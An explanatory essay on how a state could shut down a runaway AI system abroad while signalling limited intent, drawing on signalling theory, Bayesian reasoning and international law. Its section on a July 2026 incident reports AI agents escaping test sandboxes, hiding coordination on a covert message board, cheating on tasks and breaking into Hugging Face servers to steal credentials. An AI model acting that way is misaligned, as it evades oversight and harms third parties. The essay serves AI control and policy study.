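# Designing an AI emergency shutdown to signal limited and non-hostile intent

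## What is a cross-border AI emergency shutdown, and why might it look like an attack?

A cross-border AI emergency shutdown is an urgent operation in which one state disables computers on another state's territory to stop an AI system that its operators no longer control. The acting state is the state or group of states that carries out or orders the operation, and the host state is the one where the computers are. Even if the acting state means well, host-state officials will see foreigners interfering with their country's infrastructure, and they may have only hours to judge whether an attack has begun.

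The acting state can plan the operation with that judgement in mind. It can choose reversible disconnection, which means cutting a system off from its accounts, network or power in a way that lets the operator restore it later without replacing equipment. It can leave certain military, government or essential civilian computing running (the spared systems). It can admit host observers, people whom the host state appoints to watch the operation or inspect its records. It can also announce what it is doing and when it will stop. Whether any of this persuades a suspicious government depends a good deal on how easily an attacker could do the same. This is why theorists of signalling care about costly signals, which are acts that a hostile state would find more burdensome or less useful than a well-meaning state would.

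### Machines, operators and customers

A data centre is a building that houses computers and their power supply and cooling. Those that serve advanced AI are hard to hide. They draw hundreds of megawatts at fixed sites with known addresses, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and a standard cabinet there holds 32 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work.

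The data centre operator runs the building and its machines. Customers rent time on the machines, and a program or service that runs there for a customer is called a workload. One building can hold a ministry's tax records and an AI company's newest model on the same kind of chip, perhaps in neighbouring cabinets. The affected customers in a shutdown are those whose workloads stop, and most of them may have nothing to do with the AI system. The operator may also be foreign. Amazon runs data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so a shutdown there would affect an American company as well as its local customers.

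A hypothetical site in the host state has 20,000 AI chips, which fill 625 cabinets at the density above. A runaway AI system is running on 3,000 of the chips that companies rent.

| Who uses the chips | Share of the site | Chips | Chips running the runaway system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 70% | 14,000 | 3,000 |
| Civil ministries | 20% | 4,000 | 0 |
| Armed forces | 10% | 2,000 | 0 |

This site is modest compared with Project Rainier, the Anthropic-Amazon site in Indiana. Help Net Security puts Project Rainier at the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, more than twenty times as many.

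The runaway system runs on 3,000 chips in about 94 cabinets, 15% of the building. If the acting state cuts power to the whole site, it also stops the work on 17,000 other chips, 6,000 of which serve the host government. If it cuts off only the 3,000, the other work continues, but the state must identify those chips correctly. An officer who finds the army's 2,000 chips offline cannot tell from that alone that the target was a company's model in the same building.

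### A real escape

In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models escaped during a test, which observers called the first real-world case of AI slipping out of human control, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

OpenAI was measuring how well the models could break into software, with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent (a running copy of a model that can take actions on a computer) worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The agents found flaws in an internal service that fetched software packages, and they reached the internet through it. They also used the service as a message board, where they left one another notes and requests for help. Agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for answers elsewhere,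 including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 11 they were running commands on its servers. A day later they had spread across several of its server clusters and taken credentials from machines in four regions. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's summary of their findings, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

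The models apparently did all this to cheat on a test, but nobody at Hugging Face could have known that at the time. The company announced the break-in on July 16, and it went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, and staff began stopping the test runs that day. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers, and disclosed it on July 21.

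A host government could easily be in Hugging Face's position, or a worse one. It may not know that a runaway system is on its territory. The acting state would then have to deliver the unwelcome news that the system exists and that foreigners are switching it off, and the host could not quickly check either claim.

Such a system also doesn't have to stay in one building. On July 28, in an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, using one as a relay and another to store data. As Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, there is "no single plug to pull". The 20,000-chip example is the easy case, with the whole system on one site.

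During the July escape, people with authority over the machines could still stop it. Hugging Face's staff had already halted the activity on their own servers, and OpenAI ended its test runs and later deactivated the prototype model involved. A foreign state would have reason to step in only if the operator couldn't act, wouldn't act, or was taking too long. American legislators have started planning for such cases at home. News of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security turn off an AI system that might cause "catastrophic harm" and would make developers build in the means to do it. This approach helps with developers a government can command, but much less with machines run by companies under another country's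 authority.

### What the host has agreed to

Much depends on what the host government knew and accepted beforehand.

In a consented shutdown, the host government requests the operation or agrees to it. Its own officials might disconnect the hardware while the acting state supplies the evidence. This is by far the least alarming arrangement, but some suspicion remains because consent covers only a particular act. If foreign technicians spend a day inside the 20,000-chip site to deal with 94 cabinets, the host's armed forces will want to know what they did near the other cabinets, and the ministry that agreed may not have consulted the military first.

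In a notified shutdown, the acting state tells the host government beforehand but does not have its agreement. The host may have refused, or may still be deciding when the shutdown begins. Its officials hear the explanation before the outage and can start checking whether anything strange is running on those 3,000 chips. The risk is that a warning can leak. An operator with money at stake might move the workload somewhere safer, and a capable AI system that can read the operator's messages might move itself. The July incident gives some reason to take that risk seriously. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the package service in early July after an outage, which wiped the agents' message board before anyone had understood its importance. OpenAI found that by July 8 the agents had regained internet access and set up another board. Half-measures and delay may give a system of this kind time to recover.

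In an unannounced shutdown, the host government discovers the outage before it hears the reason. Until then, its officials can judge the operation only by what stopped, what kept running, and whether anything is broken, so the operation's design matters most during this period.

A single operation can pass through all of these. The acting state might disconnect the chips at two in the morning, telephone the host's foreign ministry at three and have its agreement by noon. If the ministry instead tells it to stop, the acting state has to decide whether to continue against an explicit refusal, which will look much more hostile than continuing without an answer.

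### Why the host would suspect sabotage

Strategists have already described how a state might disable a rival's AI, and an emergency shutdown closely fits their description. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers are entering a condition of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper lists the possible actions in order of escalation, starting with espionage. Covert sabotage comes next, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often, so that the finished AI performs poorly for no apparent reason. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them follow, then physical strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

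A state that cuts off a foreign data centre's network or power without consent is on the escalation ladder's rung for open cyberattacks, one below missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons a state might sabotage a rival's AI project: the rival may lose control of its AI, or it may keep control and become too strong. The first is also the reason for an emergency shutdown. They argue that either outcome threatens every other state's survival and so justifies disabling the project. If the 3,000 chips in the example were running the host state's most promising model, switching them off would set the host back by the same amount whether the acting state feared an accident or feared losing a race. A state that feared losing a race would also have good reason to say it feared an accident.

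The covert part of the ladder makes this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training an AI model is unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A host that gets its machines back in working order therefore can't conclude that nobody tampered with their contents.

To prevent misreadings, the same strategists do urge states to make the ladder explicit and to open their projects to inspection, so that rivals don't disable data centres that merely serve consumers. Inspection could help a great deal if the two states had arranged it beforehand. The ladder alone is of limited help, because states can agree on how severe an act is without knowing its motive.

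In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, Barnett and Scher (2025) are unsure that a standoff based on sabotage is likely or would be stable. But a host state's officials don't need to accept the whole theory to be suspicious of a shutdown. They only need to find sabotage plausible, and it has many precedents. Barnett and Scher list Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons work, American cyber operations against North Korea's, and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. There is no comparable list of benign shutdowns. An Axios review of existing and proposed kill switches describes company tools and a plan for chips that need a licence to run, but reports no case of a state shutting down a runaway AI system abroad.

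Some analysts would count the outage as a loss of national strength whatever its purpose. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models AI as an instrument of national power, measured partly by the total computing a country can field. In the model, each rival chooses which of the other's resources to degrade. The model is qualitative and assumes that AI is important to national power, so it is poor evidence of what any government believes. But it does show how naturally a defence ministry could interpret 3,000 chips going offline as enemy action.

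In the recent war, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American technology companies as possible military targets in the Gulf, on the same list as the defence contractor Boeing. It also threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but did not carry out the threat. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

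The damage was still affecting Amazon's cloud business in September, when the company gave up on recovering the data in one of its three Emirati zones and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes the outage as a test of the Gulf's AI ambitions.

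Any government with large data centres now has to treat them as possible enemy targets. A disconnection is easy to tell from a drone strike because it causes no fire or other visible damage. It is much harder to tell from the start of an attack in which the computers go down first and missiles follow. A defence ministry has to worry about that possibility during the first hours.

Barnett and Scher raise two questions close to this design problem. The first is how the world would shut down a highly capable AI system that had copied itself beyond its developers' control. The second, about sabotage between states, is how retaliation could be "narrowly focused and communicated clearly" so that it does not escalate. They suggest that a state might demonstrate that its strikes would hit only data centres and not cities. A government facing retaliation usually has some idea what provoked it, but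 the country hosting a runaway AI system may have provoked nobody and may know of no danger. A narrow shutdown operation therefore has to convey why it is happening as well as where it will stop. An assurance that only data centres are at risk would also do little to reassure a country that has just lost one.

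## What makes a show of restraint believable?

A host government can see what has happened to its computers, but it has to infer why. Political scientists have studied such inferences since the Cold War, and many start from a distinction in Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Jervis separated signals, which a government can produce at will to create an impression, from indices, which observers trust because they are hard to fake. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that an index is either too burdensome to produce just for effect or too much a part of what the actor is. Later scholars mostly say "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jervis, Robert*. Cheap talk is a statement that a hostile state can make as easily as a well-meaning one.

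If the acting state phones the host's foreign ministry to say that it means no harm, that is cheap talk. The fact that the army's 2,000 chips are still running at the time of the call may be an index, depending on whether an attacker would have wanted them shut down.

Words alone can be believable when they are unwelcome. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) describes a crisis in 1876 in which the Tsar expected Germany to promise neutrality in a Russian war against Austria. Bismarck let the Russians know that Germany would not allow them to destroy Austria, and according to one Russian diplomat, they dropped the idea of war for that reason. The message was easy to send, but it upset the Tsar for days, and Germany had little reason to upset a friendly monarch over a bluff. The telephone call to the foreign ministry lacks this kind of credibility, because an attacker would also want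 the host to believe it.

### Limits the other side can recognise

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes taking something by force from bargaining for it. A strong enough country can "disarm and disable" an opponent without caring what the opponent wants, but a bargain works only if the opponent comes to prefer it. An emergency shutdown involves both. Disconnecting 3,000 chips takes technical means and nobody's agreement, but the host's officials decide whether to retaliate.

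Schelling argued that enemies who barely communicate can still keep a war limited by settling on limits that are simple and conspicuous. The armies in Europe did not use poison gas on each other in the Second World War, and in Korea the Americans kept their bombing south of the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. Both sides can recognise "no gas" without negotiating, but with "only a little gas" each side would have to guess how much counts as a little, and any increase might be either an accident or the start of something worse.

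National borders are among the most conspicuous lines there are. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling starts from them to work out which threats people believe readily and which "are bound to look like bluffs". A cross-border shutdown crosses that line before the host hears any explanation, so the acting state needs another line, further in, that the host's officials can recognise almost as easily. It could, for example, leave alone everything that belongs to the armed forces. A limit of "15% of the building" would describe the target more exactly, but officials could not recognise it from what they see. An officer who sees 3,000 chips shut down cannot tell why the number isn't 2,000, or whether it will be 5,000 tomorrow.

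Schelling also thought that restraint requires some cooperation between adversaries. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes his example of the end of the war with Japan, when the United States wanted a Japanese government that could still order soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender. An acting state has a similar reason to leave the civil ministries' 4,000 chips running. If it shuts down the systems the host's leaders use to talk to their generals, it may cut off the only people who could tell the generals to wait.

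### Who pays, and when

Most of the theory of costly signals is about threats, where the usual bluffer is a weak or half-hearted state pretending to be ready to fight. With reassurance, the worry is that a hostile state is pretending to be mild. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who studies trust between rivals, argued that a reassuring gesture has to be one that a trustworthy state would be willing to make and an untrustworthy one would hesitate to make. In Kydd's account of the end of the Cold War, Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts at cooperation succeeded only once they included costly signals such as the Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. A Soviet leader who planned to overrun western Europe would have wanted to keep the troops in eastern Europe.

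A gesture can also be ruinously expensive and still convey nothing, if a hostile state would pay just as much for it.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways a state can make a signal believable. It can sink costs by spending something at the outset that it will not get back. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, for instance by making a public commitment that voters will remember. Slantchev points out that real military moves usually do both. Mobilising troops costs money, and once they are at the border it becomes harder to back down.

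*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two categories. The four categories differ in whether the cost comes before or after the signal takes effect, and in whether it depends on what the sender does later. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A government that builds bomb shelters incurs a reducible cost, because the shelters offset part of their expense by saving lives and limiting damage if it goes to war.

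| Kind of cost | When the acting state pays | Effect of its later conduct | Possible form in a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the outset | None | Days of work to find the right 3,000 chips when cutting the building's power would be quicker |
| Installment | Later | None | Monthly payments for substitute computing for the affected customers |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to stop by a certain time |
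| Reducible | At the outset | It recovers the money if it keeps its word | A deposit with a neutral bank, returned once service resumes |

Quek's examples are about showing readiness to fight, so an acting state would have to reverse them to show restraint, as the deposit does. The deposit costs little to a state that intends to restore service, because it expects its money back, but a state that intends to keep the chips off expects to lose it. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs like this one were also the only kind that made a threat more believable even when they were small. The days of careful searching are less useful as a signal, since an attacker with a reason to be precise would spend the same time. A public promise to restore service by a deadline would also be harder on a state that intended to break it. But states are often reluctant to tie their hands, and here they have a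 respectable reason, since the runaway system may still be running at the deadline.

Precautions can make a state look ready for war even when it doesn't intend to send that signal. Quek describes how President Kennedy announced in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, that the families of American personnel had left the base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and this was among the last pieces of news to reach Nikita Khrushchev before he wrote to propose a settlement. Both steps reduced the losses the United States could expect in a war and so made its threat more credible. An acting state that fears retaliation might sensibly evacuate its embassy families or put its hospitals on alert before the shutdown begins, but to the host this would look like preparation for war. A state that wants its operation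 to be recognised as limited therefore has to consider what its own bases and hospitals are doing at the time.

### How far each sign should move the host

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes these comparisons exact. Let S stand for "the operation is a safety measure", A for "it is an attack", and E for something that the host observes. The rule gives one equation for each possibility:

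P(S given E) = P(E given S) × P(S) ÷ P(E)

P(A given E) = P(E given A) × P(A) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), which is hard to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

odds of S to A after E = odds before E × P(E given S) ÷ P(E given A)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the operation is a safety measure than if it is an attack. A ratio of 1 leaves the host's belief unchanged, however impressive the gesture looked.

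Suppose the host starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the operation is benign, or a probability of 10%, which seems fair for a government with little trust in the acting state. All the probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has the data to measure them. Assume for now that the observations are independent, so the host can multiply their likelihood ratios.

| Observation | Probability if safety | Probability if attack | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a benign purpose afterwards |
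|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible disconnection | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 18% |
| Military computing spared | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 47% |
| Public statement of aims | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 48% |
| Host observers admitted | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 90% |

After the first three observations, the odds are 2 × 4 × 1.06 to 9, or about 8.4 to 9, which is a belief of about 48%. Observers raise the odds to about 84 to 9.

Accepting observers has the largest effect because hardly any attacker would do so, even though half of all well-meaning states would also refuse. The statement has almost no effect because nearly everyone makes one.

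Silence, though, would halve the odds that the shutdown is a safety operation, because on these figures 5% of safety operations come without a statement and 10% of attacks do. A host that had seen the chips disconnected reversibly and the army spared, but then heard nothing, would put the probability of a safety operation at 31% instead of 48%. Jervis was puzzled that governments send so many signals that are easy to fake when everyone discounts them. Part of the reason may be that people expect a statement, so its absence alarms them more than its presence reassures them. Switching off the army's chips would lower the odds further than silence, because it is four times as likely in an attack as in a safety operation. On its own, it would reduce the host's belief that this is a safety operation from 10% to under 3%.

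The starting odds matter as much as any of the signs. A friendly host that began at even odds would reach 89% confidence after the first three observations and might not ask for observers. A bitter rival that began at odds of 1 to 99 would reach only 8%, and observers would raise that to 46%. The same limited operation could therefore calm one government and leave another ready to retaliate.

### Why the signs overlap

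The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent once the purpose is fixed. Among attackers, those that disconnect the chips reversibly would have to be just as likely to spare the army as those that don't. That is hard to believe, because some attackers disconnect reversibly to pass for a safety operation, and those attackers will spare the army for the same reason.

By the time the host looks at the army's chips, it has already seen a reversible disconnection. It should therefore replace the table's 0.2, the share of all attackers who would spare the army, with the share among attackers who disconnect reversibly. If that share is 53%, the likelihood ratio for sparing the army is 0.8 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.5. The three signs together then multiply the odds by 2 × 1.5 × 1.06, or about 3.2, which brings the host's belief to about 26%.

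(A figure of 53% does imply that attackers spare armies slightly more often than the table allowed: 53% of the 45% who disconnect reversibly is already 24% of all attackers. A host that insists on 20% can bring the ratio down only to 1.8, and its belief to about 30%. Either way, a good part of the reassurance has gone.)

The same problem applies to observers. If their ratio stayed at 10, they would raise the host's probability from 26% to 78%. But an attacker who has taken the disguise this far is more likely than most to let observers in. If one in five such attackers would do so, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the probability rises only to 47%, about what the three signs alone seemed to give when treated as independent.

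A state carrying out a shutdown gains little credibility by adding more gestures of the same kind. Sparing the army, the navy and the air force is closer to one sign of restraint than to three. A further sign adds credibility to the extent that an attacker already faking the earlier ones would be unwilling to give it.

### When the hostile state can pay more

*Demonstrating Restraint* applies the theory of costly signals to AI, with discouraging results for several of the methods above. Patell and Guest (2026) imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way against any rival and keep that position indefinitely. Rivals who expected the United States to threaten their survival might start a war to stop it in time, so Patell and Guest ask how it could convince them that it would hold back.

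In the model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B waits, A gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose, for illustration, that A would lose 10 in a war, and that exploiting the advantage is worth 40 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained A will give up at most 10 to send a signal that prevents the war, because giving up more would be worse than the war itself. An aggressive A will give up as much as 50, because the signal both saves it the 10 and gains it the 40. So no sunk cost that a restrained A would accept is large enough to deter an aggressive one.

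Installment costs fail in the same way. In the games Fearon analysed, leaders making threats never bluff with costly signals. In Patell and Guest's model, however, the state with the worst intentions also has the most to gain from looking harmless.

Tied hands and reducible costs can do better because the penalty falls only on misconduct. If A stands to lose more than 40 by exploiting its advantage, even an aggressive A won't do so. B doesn't learn which kind of state it is facing, but it doesn't need to. However, Patell and Guest doubt that the penalty would usually be that large. For example, they say American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country gained by it.

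They identify two further problems. The power-shift problem is that a penalty has to deter A even after A has become far stronger. A deposit that looks enormous today might matter little to a country whose economy powerful AI has transformed, and a country that dominates the world may not care what others think of it. The type-shift problem is that A's intentions can change. Elections bring in new people, and officials who were sincere when they made a promise may feel differently once they can break it safely. In the model, B should wait only while the probability that a restrained A turns aggressive is no greater than B's loss from war divided by its loss from being exploited. If those losses are 10 and 200, B can tolerate at most a 5% chance that A turns aggressive.

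A six-hour shutdown avoids much of the power-shift problem because the acting state's power barely changes in that time, and any penalty it feared at the start still applies at the end. The problem returns if the operation itself changes the balance of power. Suppose the 3,000 chips were running the host's best model and the acting state has a competing model. Every extra day offline then shifts the balance further toward the acting state, and after some months it might willingly forfeit its deposit. Anything that technicians leave behind in the building raises the same problem, since a hidden way back in would outlast the outage.

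Type shift is also a small worry over six hours, because the same ministers and officers will normally be in charge throughout. Their aims could still change if, for example, the operation goes well, the host does nothing, and somebody in the acting state's capital suggests leaving the chips off for another month. Both problems grow with time, so restraint is easier to believe in a short operation than in a long one with the same limits.

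The host is worse off than State B in one respect. State B worries about what A will do next, but it knows what A has done so far. The host doesn't even know everything the acting state is doing at that moment, in that building or elsewhere.

The host can also use Patell and Guest's inequality to work out how sure it needs to be that the operation is benign. If waiting through a real attack would do twice as much harm as retaliating, the host should hold back so long as it puts the chance of a benign purpose at 50% or more. If waiting would do ten times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. The first three signs give a 48% chance, just short of the lower threshold, even assuming the signs are independent. With observers, the chance is the 90% shown in the table, which barely reaches the higher threshold.

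The thresholds are somewhat reassuring for the acting state. Patell and Guest stress that, in their own case, a rival doesn't have to be certain of anyone's good intentions, only confident enough in them that violence looks like the worse option.

### Could an attacker copy every limit?

A sceptical defence minister in the host state could conclude from all this that restraint is worthless as evidence. A patient attacker can disconnect the chips reversibly, leave the army alone, welcome observers and restore everything on schedule, then exploit the resulting trust later. Patell and Guest's result about sunk costs supports this view, since the state with more to gain will accept greater losses to disguise its intent.

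The best reply is that some limits deny an attacker what it wants, so their value as evidence depends on which attack the host fears.

Leaving the army's computers on is good evidence that a shutdown is not meant to stop the army from detecting incoming missiles, because an attacker with that aim would need them off. This evidence holds only while the computers stay on, and it is weaker if the army keeps its important systems in another building. Sparing the army is not good evidence against an attacker who wants to hold back the host's AI industry. The promising model is on the companies' chips, so this attacker could spare the army, make every disconnection reversible and still succeed if the outage lasted long enough, which only early restoration would prevent.

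A spy is even harder to detect, because an attacker who wants to copy data or tamper with the machines may prefer a short, tidy operation that leaves everything running afterwards. The only limit that would hinder such an attacker is the presence of observers who can see what the technicians do. An attacker who wants to blackmail the host by keeping its chips off until it makes a concession would lose that leverage by switching them back on without one.

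So the 0.2 in the table for sparing the army is an average over several kinds of attacker. If the host is sure that the only plausible attacker is a commercial or strategic rival in AI, the figure might be 0.8 and the likelihood ratio 1. The acting state could then spare every army computer in the country and reassure nobody. It would do better to work out what the host suspects it of wanting and give that up.

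The strongest form of this approach is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the feared harm very difficult or impossible whatever the state later wants. If the host could be sure of such a guarantee, it would no longer have to guess at motives, and imitation would stop being a danger. But being sure is hard. In Patell and Guest's setting, a rival would have to check that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that no others are hidden. The host faces a similar problem, since it is far easier to confirm that the army's chips are running than to confirm that nobody has tampered with them.

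Narrow guarantees are easier to check than broad ones. Patell and Guest compare a weapon that will fire only in response to an attack with one that will not work outside a certain area. The first restriction depends on interpreting a confusing political situation, while the second depends only on the weapon's location. An acting state could similarly choose limits that require the host to check only which cabinets are off and who has entered the room.

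The minister's objection still applies to an attacker who really does give up everything this time in order to exploit the host's trust next time. During the present operation, this attacker does the host no more harm than a sincere state would, and retaliating against it would gain the host little. The danger lies in the next operation. The host can protect itself by starting that operation from low odds of sincerity again, and by not giving foreign technicians freer access because an earlier shutdown went well.

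Limits that deprive an attacker of what it wants may also hinder a state that is sincerely trying to stop an AI system. If the runaway system spreads from the companies' chips to the ministries' or the army's, the acting state may have to choose between keeping its limit and stopping the system. If this happens so often that only 40% of safety operations spare the army, the likelihood ratio for sparing it falls from 4 to 2. Breaking the limit would also become weaker evidence of an attack, since it would cut the odds that the operation is sincere by a quarter instead of three quarters.

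## Which legal rules already define a limited and temporary measure?

The armies that kept to "no gas" in Europe could point to a treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Foreign ministries employ lawyers who know such rules, so a host can recognise a limit from international law more easily than one the acting state invents during the crisis. No treaty explicitly governs cyber operations, and O'Meara (2025), in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*, thinks one unlikely soon. However, general rules do cover when a state may temporarily set aside its obligations to another state. The International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of legal experts, collected them in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments mostly accept them as a fair statement of customary law, which grows out of what states do and regard as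 binding.

The Articles list six circumstances that excuse an otherwise unlawful act. One is consent, which covers a shutdown only to the extent that the host has agreed to it. Without consent, an acting state would have to rely on countermeasures, self-defence or necessity.

### Does a shutdown break any rule?

The acting state needs a legal excuse if its technicians enter the data centre uninvited, because they have violated the host's sovereignty, its authority over its own territory. Whether it needs one to disable the 3,000 chips from abroad is less clear. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) report in *The Plea of Necessity* that the United Kingdom doubted in 2018 whether sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right. No other state shared that view when they wrote, but the others disagreed on how much a remote operation must do before it breaks the rule. Physical damage, injury or permanent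 loss of function is enough. Arimatsu and Schmitt give the example of a foreign state that repeatedly interrupts a power grid without damaging it. France would probably call that a violation, and some other governments might not. The status of a six-hour disconnection is similarly unsettled.

It is also unsettled whether such a shutdown would be a use of force, though making it reversible strengthens the case that it would not. Some lawyers would count an operation as force if it permanently disabled a system, even without physical damage. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue that most cyber sabotage is not a use of force. They also think that carefully designed sabotage could avoid the ban on intervention, which forbids coercing a state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself.

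Their example is a secret American effort to corrupt the data China uses to train its AI. An acting state that borrowed their argument would be using a defence made for sabotage, so the host would learn nothing about its intent. If the acting state instead admits that it needs an excuse and names one, it accepts conditions that the host's lawyers can check.

### Countermeasures need a guilty host

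A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state uses to press another state to stop breaking international law and repair the harm. Articles 49 to 53 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility already contain most of the rules that a designer of restrained operations would want.

| Article | Rule | Application to the 20,000-chip site |
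|---|---|---|
| 49 | Suspend obligations only for the time being, and in a way that allows them to resume as far as possible | Disconnect the 3,000 chips without wrecking them |
| 50 | Use no force, threaten none, and respect basic human rights and diplomatic immunity | No strike on the building or its power station |
| 51 | Keep the measure in proportion to the injury suffered | An outage on the other 17,000 chips counts against the acting state |
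| 52 | Call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate | Telephone the host's foreign ministry first |
| 53 | Stop as soon as the other state has complied | Reconnect once the host has ended its breach and made good the harm |

In urgent cases, Article 52 lets the injured state act to preserve its rights before it gives notice or offers talks. The International Law Commission was concerned that a state with warning could move its assets out of reach, much as a warned operator might move a workload. But the injured state must still call on the other state to comply, so even an urgent countermeasure is a poor model for a completely unannounced shutdown. The duty to choose reversible measures is not absolute either, since the Commission accepted that some effects cannot be undone.

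A shutdown is hard to justify as a countermeasure because the host state must have done something wrong. A company's runaway AI system is not an organ of the host state and is not acting on its government's instructions. The acting state could argue that the host breached a duty of due diligence, the duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm foreign states. Germany accepts such a duty in cyberspace, while Israel has rejected it. Even on Germany's view, a host that did not know about the system, or could not stop it, has not breached the duty. If the acting state disconnects the chips as a countermeasure and the host turns out to have done nothing wrong, the acting state has itself broken the law.

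Proportionality is also a problem, because a countermeasure is judged against the harm already suffered, not against what it would take to end the danger. Suppose the runaway system has so far only stolen some passwords in the acting state, but engineers can stop it only by cutting power to the whole building. The outage might be necessary to end the danger and still be excessive as a countermeasure.

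Countermeasures make more sense after the host state has refused to act. If its ministry has seen convincing evidence and can disconnect the chips but decides to leave them running, the acting state can plausibly accuse the host of a breach. It can also tell the host how to end the measure.

### Self-defence alleges an armed attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state use force, alone or with allies, in response to an armed attack. The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, but the United States treats any unlawful use of force as enough to justify self-defence. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, no state had relied on self-defence to respond to a cyber operation as of 2021.

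A runaway system that crashed trains or poisoned a water supply might cause harm on that scale, but the acting state would still have to explain who had attacked it. Since September 11, 2001, the United States and some other governments have claimed a right to strike armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them, but other states dispute it. Applying the claim to software that nobody controls would extend it further. Corn and Jensen think a host state's development of powerful AI is extremely unlikely, on its own, to count as an imminent armed attack.

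Even where the self-defence argument works, making it sends an awkward message, because a government that invokes Article 51 announces that it considers force lawful in the present situation. The host's defence ministry, already worried that missiles will follow the outage, would hear that the legal case for launching them is ready.

### Necessity can spare the host an accusation

A plea of necessity excuses a state for breaching a duty when that was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. The plea doesn't depend on anything the host has done, but Article 25 sets strict conditions, and the acting state must meet all of them.

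Suppose the system on the 3,000 chips has broken into the controls of the acting state's power grid, and engineers expect blackouts by morning. The grid is an essential interest on almost any view (the Dutch government has named electricity, water and banking as examples). The peril is grave if it would destroy the grid or leave it largely unable to function. The acting state must also establish the danger objectively, on the evidence reasonably available at the time, rather than merely suspect it.

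The case is weaker if the system has attacked nothing yet and is only copying itself. The International Court has accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is no less "certain and inevitable" for being far off, but few forecasts about AI are that certain. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by an international group of experts on how existing law applies to cyber operations, is more permissive and would let a state act when its last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass. This reading suits a shutdown, since a system that is easy to disconnect now may be impossible to find within days. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, objects to it because a state could also use it as a pretext. The acting state would have a stronger case if it relied on what the system has already done.

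Most pleas of necessity that reach a court fail on the requirement that the breach be the "only way". An alternative counts even if it is costly or inconvenient. If the host is willing and able to disconnect the chips itself, the acting state cannot plead necessity. A foreign government could not have pleaded necessity over the July escape either, because the companies involved were able to stop it themselves. The same requirement limits how much the acting state may switch off. If cutting off 3,000 chips would work about as well as cutting off 20,000, the state must leave the other 17,000 running.

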